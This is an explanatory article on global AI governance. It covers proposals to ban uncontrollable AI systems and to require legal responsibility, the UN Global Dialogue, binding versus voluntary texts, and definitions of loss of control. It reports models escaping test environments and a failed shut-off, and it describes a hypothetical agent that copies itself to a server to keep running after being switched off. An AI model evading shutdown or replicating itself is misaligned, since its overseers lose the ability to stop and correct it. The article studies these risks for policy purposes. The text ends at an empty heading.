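# Banning uncontrollable AI systems and requiring traceable legal responsibility: the debate over binding global rules

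## The two proposals and the groups that debate them

Two proposals recur in international talks on rules for artificial intelligence (AI). One would ban AI systems that the people in charge of them cannot reliably stop, correct or confine. The other would require that some person or organisation be legally responsible for each consequence of an AI system. Neither is a global rule today, but in their strong forms both would be binding in every country, meaning that they would create a legal duty, as a statute or a treaty in force does.

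In a hypothetical case, a small wholesaler lets an AI system compare suppliers, place orders and pay invoices. The owner switches it off after noticing that it is ordering far too much. The orders continue because the system had already started a copy of itself on a rented server, and nobody at the firm has the password. The ban would make it illegal to use such a system, however much money it had saved the firm.

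To illustrate the responsibility rule, suppose a clinic uses an AI system to manage its appointments. The system delays an urgent scan by three months, during which the patient's cancer spreads. The clinic blames the firm that sold the software. That firm blames the company that built the underlying model, which replies that the clinic had changed the settings. Nobody kept a log that would let a judge work out who is right. The responsibility rule would require these companies to keep such records and would settle in advance which of them must answer to the patient.

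Supporters of the ban worry that ordinary law mostly works after the event. A court orders compensation or a regulator imposes a fine, and by then, the law assumes, somebody has been able to make the harm stop. Recent events have given them some material: according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that AI models had broken out of test environments, and on 20 September an automatic shut-off failed and a model ran on for over two hours. (Engineers then stopped it by hand, so that episode is better evidence of a failed safeguard than of a system beyond anyone's control.)

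The responsibility rule addresses a different complaint, that people harmed by an AI system may have nowhere to sue even when they know which company made it. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) describes companies that avoid compliance by having no legal presence in some of the countries where people use their products, so the same system can face rigorous scrutiny in one country and almost none in another.

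Neither rule would make the other unnecessary. Even with perfect records and a clearly liable owner, the wholesaler's purchasing system would keep ordering. The clinic's system can be stopped with a button, but stopping it does not help the patient.

### Some terms

The wholesaler's system is an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or sending payments, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to act on. The company that builds a model is its developer. The deployer is whoever puts the model to use, like the clinic in the second example. There may be several firms in between, and much of the argument about responsibility is over how to divide it among them.

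Some developers publish a model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy and run this "open-weight" model. Such models are a problem for both proposals because the developer cannot recall the copies or know who is running them.

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means having to pay for it. Only a legal person can be liable, meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold duties, own assets, be sued and be punished by courts. Lawyers and philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an AI system causes harm and nobody meets the legal or moral conditions for being held responsible.

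A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that a rule forbids outright, whatever its benefits. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 public appeal, took its name from the term. A ban on uncontrollable systems would be one possible red line, but most of those that campaigners brought to the UN in 2026 concern particular uses, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse accordingly). People who say they want red lines may therefore want quite different laws.

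### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

All governments can discuss both proposals in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! piece by three international lawyers, describes it as the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate. Earlier talks mostly took place in smaller forums such as the G7, a group of rich democracies.

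That mandate is modest. In the wording quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, governments and others meet there to discuss international cooperation, "share best practices and lessons learned" and hold open discussions, with the aim of supporting sustainable development and narrowing digital divides. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Global governance of AI*, a briefing for members of parliament, states that neither the Dialogue nor its sister body, a scientific panel of 40 independent experts that reports to it every year, can set binding rules for governments or the AI industry. Even unanimous support in Geneva for a ban would therefore have created no legal duty. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) made much the same point before either body started work, noting that the new mechanisms do not aim to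 enforce a universal approach.

Most of the UN's 193 members took part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, though attendance figures vary. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same number of countries, along with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries, while EJIL: Talk! gives more than 4,200 participants and "nearly 170 States". Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and one of the two Co-Chairs, told reporters that more than 4,000 people from 170 countries took part, as Donmez reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*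 (2026). Perhaps some of these counts include people who registered but did not attend.

The resolution names seven themes, which the organisers grouped into four clusters:

- the opportunities and implications of AI, from the economic to the linguistic
- AI divides between countries, and how to close them through capacity-building and access
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and whether national approaches can work together
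- human rights, with transparency, accountability and human oversight

The responsibility rule belongs in the human rights cluster. A ban on uncontrollable systems does not clearly belong to any one cluster and could fall under safety or human oversight.

According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. On safety, he asked countries to agree on how they test systems, measure risk and "assign responsibility", and called for common baselines for frontier systems, the most capable ones of their time. His red lines concerned human rights. In justice, healthcare and policing, he said, machines can inform, "but humans must decide and answer". Capacity meant skills, data and affordable computing power for developing countries, with a Global Fund for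 AI to help pay for them. He used transparency to mean that AI companies should disclose the carbon, water and land their systems use, rather than to mean records of how a system reached a decision.

Guterres thus backed the idea behind the responsibility rule in general terms. He also called for a child safety pledge from companies, and said that when AI harms a child the answer must never be "the algorithm did it". He did not ask for a ban on uncontrollable systems, although he warned that institutions built for machines that follow commands are not ready for "machines that decide". He did demand that international law prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, machines that select and attack people without human control. These weapons are outside the scope of the Dialogue, which he noted covers only civilian AI.

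### What people asked the UN for

From January 2026 the organisers held regional and thematic consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online, which carried the UN's opening-day announcement, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July.

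The debate is partly a contest between rich countries' worries about dangerous AI and poor countries' worries about missing out. The *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls for financing, measurable progress and capacity-building for the Global South, and mentions no prohibition in its headline message. But enforceable rules also require capacity. A government without trained regulators could not check whether a system is controllable, and its courts would struggle to assign responsibility if a clinic, a software firm and a model developer all blamed each other.

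The ranking also doesn't measure support for the ban, because the consultation form let each respondent tick up to four of the resolution's seven themes, and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was a single, broad option. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, ticked it. But in its submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Alliance urges the UN to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety" and to prioritise harms that people already suffer, such as labour exploitation in data work, over hypothetical future risks.

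The Alliance nonetheless wanted prohibitions. It said that to succeed, the Dialogue in Geneva should produce agreed definitions of red lines, which it described as boundaries marking applications and practices that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, democracy and the well-being of society. It also wanted a shared understanding of how to put moratoria (temporary bans) into practice. On responsibility, the Alliance complained that no meaningful mechanism exists to hold companies accountable across jurisdictions, and it warned of "ethics dumping", which means testing experimental AI in countries with no rules against it.

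Agreed definitions would not by themselves prohibit anything. *Drawing the Line* (2026), which the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital published three days before the meeting, goes further and calls for enforceable red lines, with governments paying for the monitoring. It argues that this would create no new legal obligations, because human rights law already requires states to restrict practices that nobody can show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and red lines apply the same principle to AI. To decide where the lines should go, the organisation separates harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is enough. Its examples of the second kind are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people.

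That test works well for social scoring but poorly for the wholesaler's purchasing agent, because buying stock is an innocent purpose and the problem is that nobody can make the agent stop. The organisation's broader definition, which covers any system posing unacceptable risk to human rights, might cover the agent, but loss of control is not among its examples.

Global Partners Digital also says that governments, technologists, civil society and faith leaders broadly agree on where several of the lines belong. The speeches in Geneva give limited support to this claim about governments. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly invoked human rights law. An omission from a short speech is weak evidence of opposition,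 but it hardly shows agreement on a list of bans either.

Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher working in Germany, asks the UN in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* to put human accountability for AI, and human control of it, before anything else. She wants a clear statement that AI is an artefact, and in most cases a product, to which due diligence and legal liability apply as they do to other products. She has also argued at length against treating AI systems as legal persons. She left the safety box unticked and wants "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

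Bryson writes in her submission that AI "must express the intentions of its operators", because only then can anyone hold the operators to account for what they do with it. An uncontrollable system would seem to fail that condition almost by definition. So although Bryson dismisses one of the best-known arguments for the ban, someone could start from her premise and reach a similar position. She does not do so herself, and she would probably dislike a single world rule, because she thinks overly centralised regulation makes it easier for companies to capture the regulators. She prefers that jurisdictions differ and cooperate.

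### The Co-Chairs' summary

The Eastleigh Voice's *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* reports that legal responsibility for harm caused by AI was the main topic on the second day in Geneva. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, argued that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of safety standards. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni of Morocco said that very few lawyers can understand what goes on inside AI systems and that AI researchers sometimes lack the tools to do so, which makes it hard to trace a harm to its cause.

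After the meeting, five civil society coalitions set out in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) what they wanted the Co-Chairs to write in their official summary. Some of their requests were close to the two proposals. They asked for clear prohibitions or moratoria on uses such as mass surveillance, AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and AI decisions without meaningful human control. They also asked for international work on liability, including how to trace harms to specific design choices and how to distribute accountability when many firms contribute to one system. They wanted national laws to require an accountable actor in every decision-making process that uses AI.

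The Co-Chairs, Tammsaar and Egriselda López of El Salvador, released their summary on 8 September 2026. It is 18 pages long, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Co-Chairs name four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reproduces. The first is that AI holds significant promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that persistent divides in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation. The third is human rights, particularly protecting children from AI-related harms. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a distinctive platform for bringing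 the parties together.

None of the four areas mentions a prohibition, a red line or legal liability. The human rights paragraph comes closest, but it states only that these rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" and sets no consequence for ignoring them. The Co-Chairs were listing points on which they saw agreement forming, so the omission suggests that they saw none forming on a ban or a liability rule. It is very little evidence of how many participants wanted either.

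A forum of this kind may not be able to do much better. The Center on International Cooperation points out that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum everyone will accept. Donmez reported that Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said on the opening day that governments and companies should move ahead with protections for children without waiting for all 193 member states to agree on a framework. At the same event, Tammsaar called the risks "very real" and cautioned that governments should not "stop the innovation".

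The Dialogue will hold its second round in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, took office in October 2026. The Center on International Cooperation expects them to work towards common understandings on the priority areas for international AI governance.

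## What makes a global rule binding, and who wants one

Because the UN Dialogue cannot create legal duties, supporters of either proposal need governments to write a treaty elsewhere, or to turn one of the existing voluntary texts on AI into law. The usual name for the second route is "hardening", though people who use the word often leave open what exactly gets harder. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, offer three measures of how law-like an arrangement is:

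- obligation, the degree to which a rule legally binds those it covers
- precision, the degree to which it defines unambiguously what they must, may or must not do
- delegation, the degree to which they have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes over it and perhaps make further rules

In these terms, a rule hardens when it rises on at least one measure and falls on none. Each measure is a matter of degree and can change independently of the others. If a rule rises on one and falls on another, there is no simple answer to whether it has hardened. Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight and precision the least when ranking arrangements, but they caution against reading their ranking strictly.

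Obligation changes what other countries can do about a broken promise. A state that breaks a treaty owes reparation to the states it has injured, and those states can bring legal claims or retaliate in proportion, for instance by withdrawing trade concessions. If it breaks a declaration that the signatories expressly made non-binding, the others can only complain and apply political pressure. According to Abbott and colleagues, only injured states have standing to bring a claim for a breach. That rule suits a ban on uncontrollable systems poorly, because the ban is meant to stop a system before it injures anyone. A treaty could avoid this problem by letting an inspectorate act before anyone is injured, which would mean more delegation.

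Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance and content out of their measures. A state can ignore a hard rule, and a treaty can demand very little or contain the same words as a voluntary declaration.

### Binding but vague, precise but voluntary

If every government ratified a one-sentence treaty requiring it to keep AI systems under meaningful human control, the duty would be legally binding. But without a court to interpret the treaty, a government could choose whichever meaning of "control" it liked. In the earlier example, it could say that the wholesaler had control because it chose and configured the purchasing system and switched off the original, or that the wholesaler had lost control because a copy kept ordering stock.

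Suppose AI companies promised to be able to halt every running copy of an agent within ten minutes, to rehearse this each month and to publish the results. Anyone could check whether a company had kept its promise, but the promise would create no duty under international law.

Older diplomacy offers examples of both combinations. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a binding treaty, but Abbott and colleagues note that most of its commitments are worded in general terms, even as exhortations. The UN climate convention requires countries to limit emissions, but only after considering their own development priorities. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an agreement between the Cold War blocs, is nonbinding but fairly precise. Its signatories ruled out registering it with the UN as a treaty.

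Governments can also weaken a binding rule by including a right to withdraw. Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. An AI treaty with the same clause might bind a country only until a rival seemed about to overtake it.

Vague wording does less damage where a court can interpret it. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, banned agreements between firms that distort competition. No one could foresee every such agreement, so the treaty left European judges and officials to build a detailed body of law on that general wording. Most international arrangements have no such court, and the parties usually interpret vague norms themselves.

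Governments can use precise rules to limit a court's power. When the charter of the International Criminal Court was negotiated in 1998, the United States asked for clear and specific definitions of each crime because it wanted to avoid giving the court broad authority. *The Concept of International Delegation* likewise says that a precise rule counts as more law-like but may leave less authority to the body that applies it. Adding the three scores into one total would hide this trade-off.

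### Five texts on AI compared

The gradings below are rough. They concern legal form only, so a low score is no criticism of the content.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Low: a recommendation to member states | Low to medium: broad principles, with a few specific limits | Low: states report on progress, and no body can rule on a breach |
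| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | High for states that ratify, once the treaty is in force | Low to medium: general principles, with wide choice of means | Low: a conference of the parties oversees it |
| EU AI Act (2024) | High | Mostly high | High: regulators can impose fines and EU courts interpret the law |
| White House accord (29 September 2026) | Low: voluntary | Low to medium: names internal controls and auditors | Low: no power to enforce |
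| Paris declaration (9 November 2026) | Low: a diplomatic statement | Low to medium: lists safeguards but sets no shared risk limits | Low: no sanctions announced |

UNESCO is the UN's education, science and culture agency. In its Recommendation, member states agreed that it should always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility for AI systems to people or existing legal entities. That is very close to the responsibility rule. Most of the world's governments have therefore already accepted the idea, in a form that obliges none of them to act on it. (The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.)

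The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The signatories include the EU and Britain, as well as the United States, Canada, Japan and Uruguay from outside Europe. Signatories are bound only once they ratify the treaty and it takes effect, which happens no sooner than three months after five states have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. National security and defence are outside its scope.

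Article 16 of the convention requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty is binding, but a government can meet it by carrying out the assessment and concluding that it needs no ban.

The EU AI Act scores highest because it is ordinary legislation. It bans certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring, and a company that breaks those bans risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. It also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. But it is the law of one region, and governments elsewhere have no duty to copy it.

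NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the White House accord, by contrast, is a legally unenforceable agreement covering internal controls and outside auditors, although President Donald Trump called it "morally binding". Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

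French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris declaration, also known as the Paris Call. The Dutch government labels its copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a "Diplomatic statement". In the French presidency's English version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories say they agree on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, quick results on matters such as incident reporting and verification, and rigorous evaluation standards. Their first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

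The Paris signatories also took a small step towards each of the two proposals. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers promised to set up mechanisms for interrupting their systems and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, covering both loss of control and malicious use. Policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, to protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty.

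A promise to build a shutdown mechanism is much weaker than a ban on systems whose mechanism fails, and the wholesaler's system also had an off switch. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that there are no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak. Libnanews (2026) found no timetable or sanctions regime in the Élysée's communiqué on the meeting. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

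### Governments: refusing the content or refusing the form

A government can reject a binding global rule because it dislikes what the rule requires, or because it accepts the requirement but doesn't want it to be a legal duty. The two refusals look alike from outside, but negotiators may win over the first government by changing the wording, while the second might sign the same wording as a non-binding pledge.

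Refusals of voluntary texts help to separate objections to content from objections to being bound, because such texts create no legal duty. In February 2025 around 60 countries signed the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris. MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) lists the EU and China among the signatories, while the United States and Britain stayed out. US Vice President JD Vance had objected to content, telling the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain, by contrast, found the text too imprecise. A government spokesperson said that the declaration "didn’t provide enough practical clarity on global governance", according to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025).

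Abbott and colleagues observe that non-binding declarations can shape expectations over time and lead to customary law or harder agreements. A government that expects this has some reason to refuse even a voluntary text, so the American refusal may have been partly about legal form after all.

By September 2026, Washington had accepted some measures that a regulator might well demand, such as the internal controls and outside auditors in the White House accord. The administration let companies promise these measures and did not make them law, so it seems to have objected more to binding rules than to their content. The US also sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to Macron's meeting in November, but it did not sign the Paris Call.

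The push for international oversight came mainly from middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but without the leading AI companies. On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The endorsing leaders declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

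The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report, describes the leaders as urging "binding safety measures", but the passages it quotes are weaker. The phrase "mandatory pre-deployment testing" appears in a request to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. The leaders ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. States would have to delegate considerably more authority to such an institution than they do now. The leaders do not say where the thresholds should lie or whether the institution's standards would be binding.

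The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports the argument of Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, that the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation. This is a good argument for a common rule but a less complete one for a binding rule, because countries sometimes follow a voluntary standard just to match everyone else. The case for a binding rule is stronger where a country or company could gain by breaking it, for example by keeping a powerful but poorly controlled system running while its rivals switch theirs off.

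The EU has gone furthest in binding its own members. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed the September call, and the EU has signed the Council of Europe treaty. Both steps suggest that the EU wants international rules, but neither is a demand for a global version of the AI Act.

Not every ally of the September group wants uniform rules. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone as participants in Macron's meeting, but their countries are not among the six signatories Stanciuc names: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain wants to advance international standards when it chairs the G20,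 a group of large economies, in 2027. The Paris Call remains open for signature, so a country missing from the list may just not have signed yet.

### China, the US–China dialogue and the Group of 77

China signed the voluntary statement in February 2025 but did not sign either of the two texts of autumn 2026. The reason could be their content, the possibility of a verifying institution, or who drafted them.

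China has meanwhile opened a separate channel with Washington. Senior US and Chinese leaders met on 20 September 2026 and pledged further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. After Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Beijing's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

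A dialogue scores close to zero on all three measures. It could still matter more than many more binding texts, because the leading AI developers are in these two countries and a treaty without both would not cover most of the systems in question. An incident channel would also let one government warn the other about a runaway system before they agree on who was at fault.

Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, all members of the Group of 77, individually endorsed the call for control.

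Many developing countries add the condition that they be able to develop and use AI themselves. On 23 November 2026, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in its capital, Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to give countries a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But she thought every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, which might be hard to reconcile with a single global ban, depending on who would decide which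 systems count as uncontrollable.

### What the companies and the Secretary-General asked for

Two company heads addressed members of the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted companies to hold off building any system until they have strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. This comes close to a ban on uncontrollable systems and puts the burden of proof on the developer, but he presented it as something companies should do. He asked governments instead for common standards, incident reporting and secure channels for sharing information about threats.

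Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for verifying what states and companies do. He was more open to a ban than Altman, but his example would prohibit a particular use of AI rather than address loss of control. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

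Ten companies signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not, although both had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Neither text is binding, so reluctance to be legally bound cannot explain why they signed only one. The two companies may have objected to particular commitments, or preferred a text that their own government backed. Executives also disagree about how fast to develop AI. According to The Brussels Times, some linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

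Guterres has grown impatient with purely voluntary restraint, warning on 16 September that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Koh and Walton (2026) argued the same day, in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, that technology leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts.

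At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called on states to develop within a year a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

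He did not specify that the framework should be a treaty. The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, and compared them with the makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he repeated his call for a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. He evidently uses that phrase when he means it, so he probably chose not to specify the legal form of the civilian framework, which leaves room for governments that would accept independent oversight but not a treaty.

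### Whether voluntary texts turn into law

Defenders of texts like the Paris Call usually argue that soft law becomes binding over time. Governments agree on principles while the subject is still uncertain, get used to working together, and add duties later. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) supports starting with soft law on the grounds that such agreements are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty and help parties with different interests to compromise. Critics reply that soft law can take the place of binding law, because a minister who has signed a declaration can tell voters that the government has acted, and the pressure for a statute fades.

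The ozone agreements are often cited as an example of hardening. Governments signed the vague but binding Vienna Convention in 1985, added the precise Montreal Protocol two years later, and afterwards developed a procedure for dealing with countries that failed to comply. Because the process began with a binding treaty, it better supports starting with something like the Council of Europe convention than starting with a pledge.

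Human rights law is closer to the precedent defenders of the Paris Call need. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was explicitly aspirational, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later turned much of it into binding duties. But the covenant was not adopted until 1966 and did not enter into force until 1976, whereas Guterres wants a framework within a year. Some regimes also don't become more law-like over time. Abbott and colleagues cite whaling, where the rules changed but stayed about equally law-like, and exchange rates, where the move from fixed to floating rates made the regime less law-like.

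So far, AI offers little evidence that soft law becomes binding by itself. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, companies committed to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. The Paris organisers left company follow-up out of the programme, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI. In the summit statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, governments only "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that the summit should have turned such commitments into requirements.

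The November 2026 signatories returned to the Seoul commitments, listing them among the foundations of the Paris Call. They also promised shutdown mechanisms, and ABC Color reports that they agreed to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository. These commitments are somewhat more precise than those of February 2025 but no more legally binding. Strictly speaking, the added precision is a form of hardening, but it would not let a court order a company to switch anything off.

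It is hard to tell from this whether the pledges are delaying legislation, because that depends on what governments would have done without them. A government that was never going to accept a treaty loses nothing by signing a declaration, and may learn something from the shared evaluations. But if Congress would otherwise have passed a safety statute, getting the White House accord instead may have been a serious loss.

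Policymakers' promise in Paris to clarify who is responsible for large-scale and cross-border harm should be easier to judge than the other commitments made there. A patient cannot claim compensation under a diplomatic statement, so the governments that signed will have to change their laws or agree a treaty to keep this promise.

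## What counts as an uncontrollable AI system

A company facing a ban on uncontrollable AI systems would need to know whether its own system is one, preferably before switching it on. "Uncontrollable" has at least four meanings. It can mean that people cannot stop the system, as when the wholesaler in the earlier example could not stop the purchasing agent because a copy kept running on a rented server. It can mean that developers cannot correct the system, because a fault comes back even after they switch it off and retrain it. It can mean that containment, the engineers' term for keeping a system's actions within a set boundary such as a closed test environment, is impossible. Or it can mean that people cannot predict the system's behaviour well enough to direct it, even if they could switch it off at any moment.

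A system can be uncontrollable in one sense and manageable in another. A chess program makes moves its programmer could not have predicted, but anyone can close it. Losing control in one sense can also make a system harder to control in another. Once a system has copied itself outside its boundary, its owner can stop only the copies they can find.

"Loss of control" roughly means that nobody can effectively direct an AI system any longer, but official definitions differ. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This covers prediction, correction and stopping but not confinement, although the Code lists self-replication as a possible source of the risk. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific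 review, uses a narrower definition, in which nobody controls the systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that the EU wording includes losses that people can reverse, while the report's wording implies that recovery is extremely difficult or impossible.

A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition. Any one of a list of behaviours is enough to meet it, including operating "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Much ordinary software misbehaviour would qualify. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, notes that a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a loss of control.

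Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worry that vague definitions of "loss of control" will encourage people to raise false alarms and eventually discredit warnings about the real danger. They looked for a better definition in other industries and didn't find one. In aviation the term can mean a plane leaving its flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

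One proposal divides loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. A law that punished only the strict degree would never produce a conviction, so a usable ban has to cover milder events, or systems that might cause strict loss of control.

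### Uncontrollable or merely uncontrolled

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely say what control is before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account this takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them
- a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening
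- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety
- parts whose own goals fit the overall goal well enough

The wholesaler's owner saw the excess orders and decided to end them, but the intervention failed because one switch was not enough to stop both copies of the system.

Control in this sense depends on who is exercising it. The wholesaler has lost control of the copy, but the company that rents out the server could presumably cut it off in a minute. So a claim that a system is uncontrollable is incomplete until someone specifies who was trying to control it, by what means and in how much time. If a small firm cannot stop a system overnight, the system's developer or a national cybersecurity agency may still be able to stop it within a week.

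An uncontrolled system differs from an uncontrollable one in that the people in charge could have stopped, corrected or confined it but didn't. They may have been careless, unaware that anything was wrong, or unwilling to interrupt valuable work. Ordinary negligence law can already apply to a person who ignores a working off switch. A ban on uncontrollable systems is meant for cases where no such switch exists.

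After a failure, it is hard to tell an uncontrollable system from one that was controlled negligently, because nearly every failure looks avoidable in hindsight. Investigators can usually find an ignored alarm or a door left open. A developer could therefore admit negligence after each disaster but argue that its system had been controllable all along, which would keep the product legal.

### The claim that nobody could contain a superintelligence

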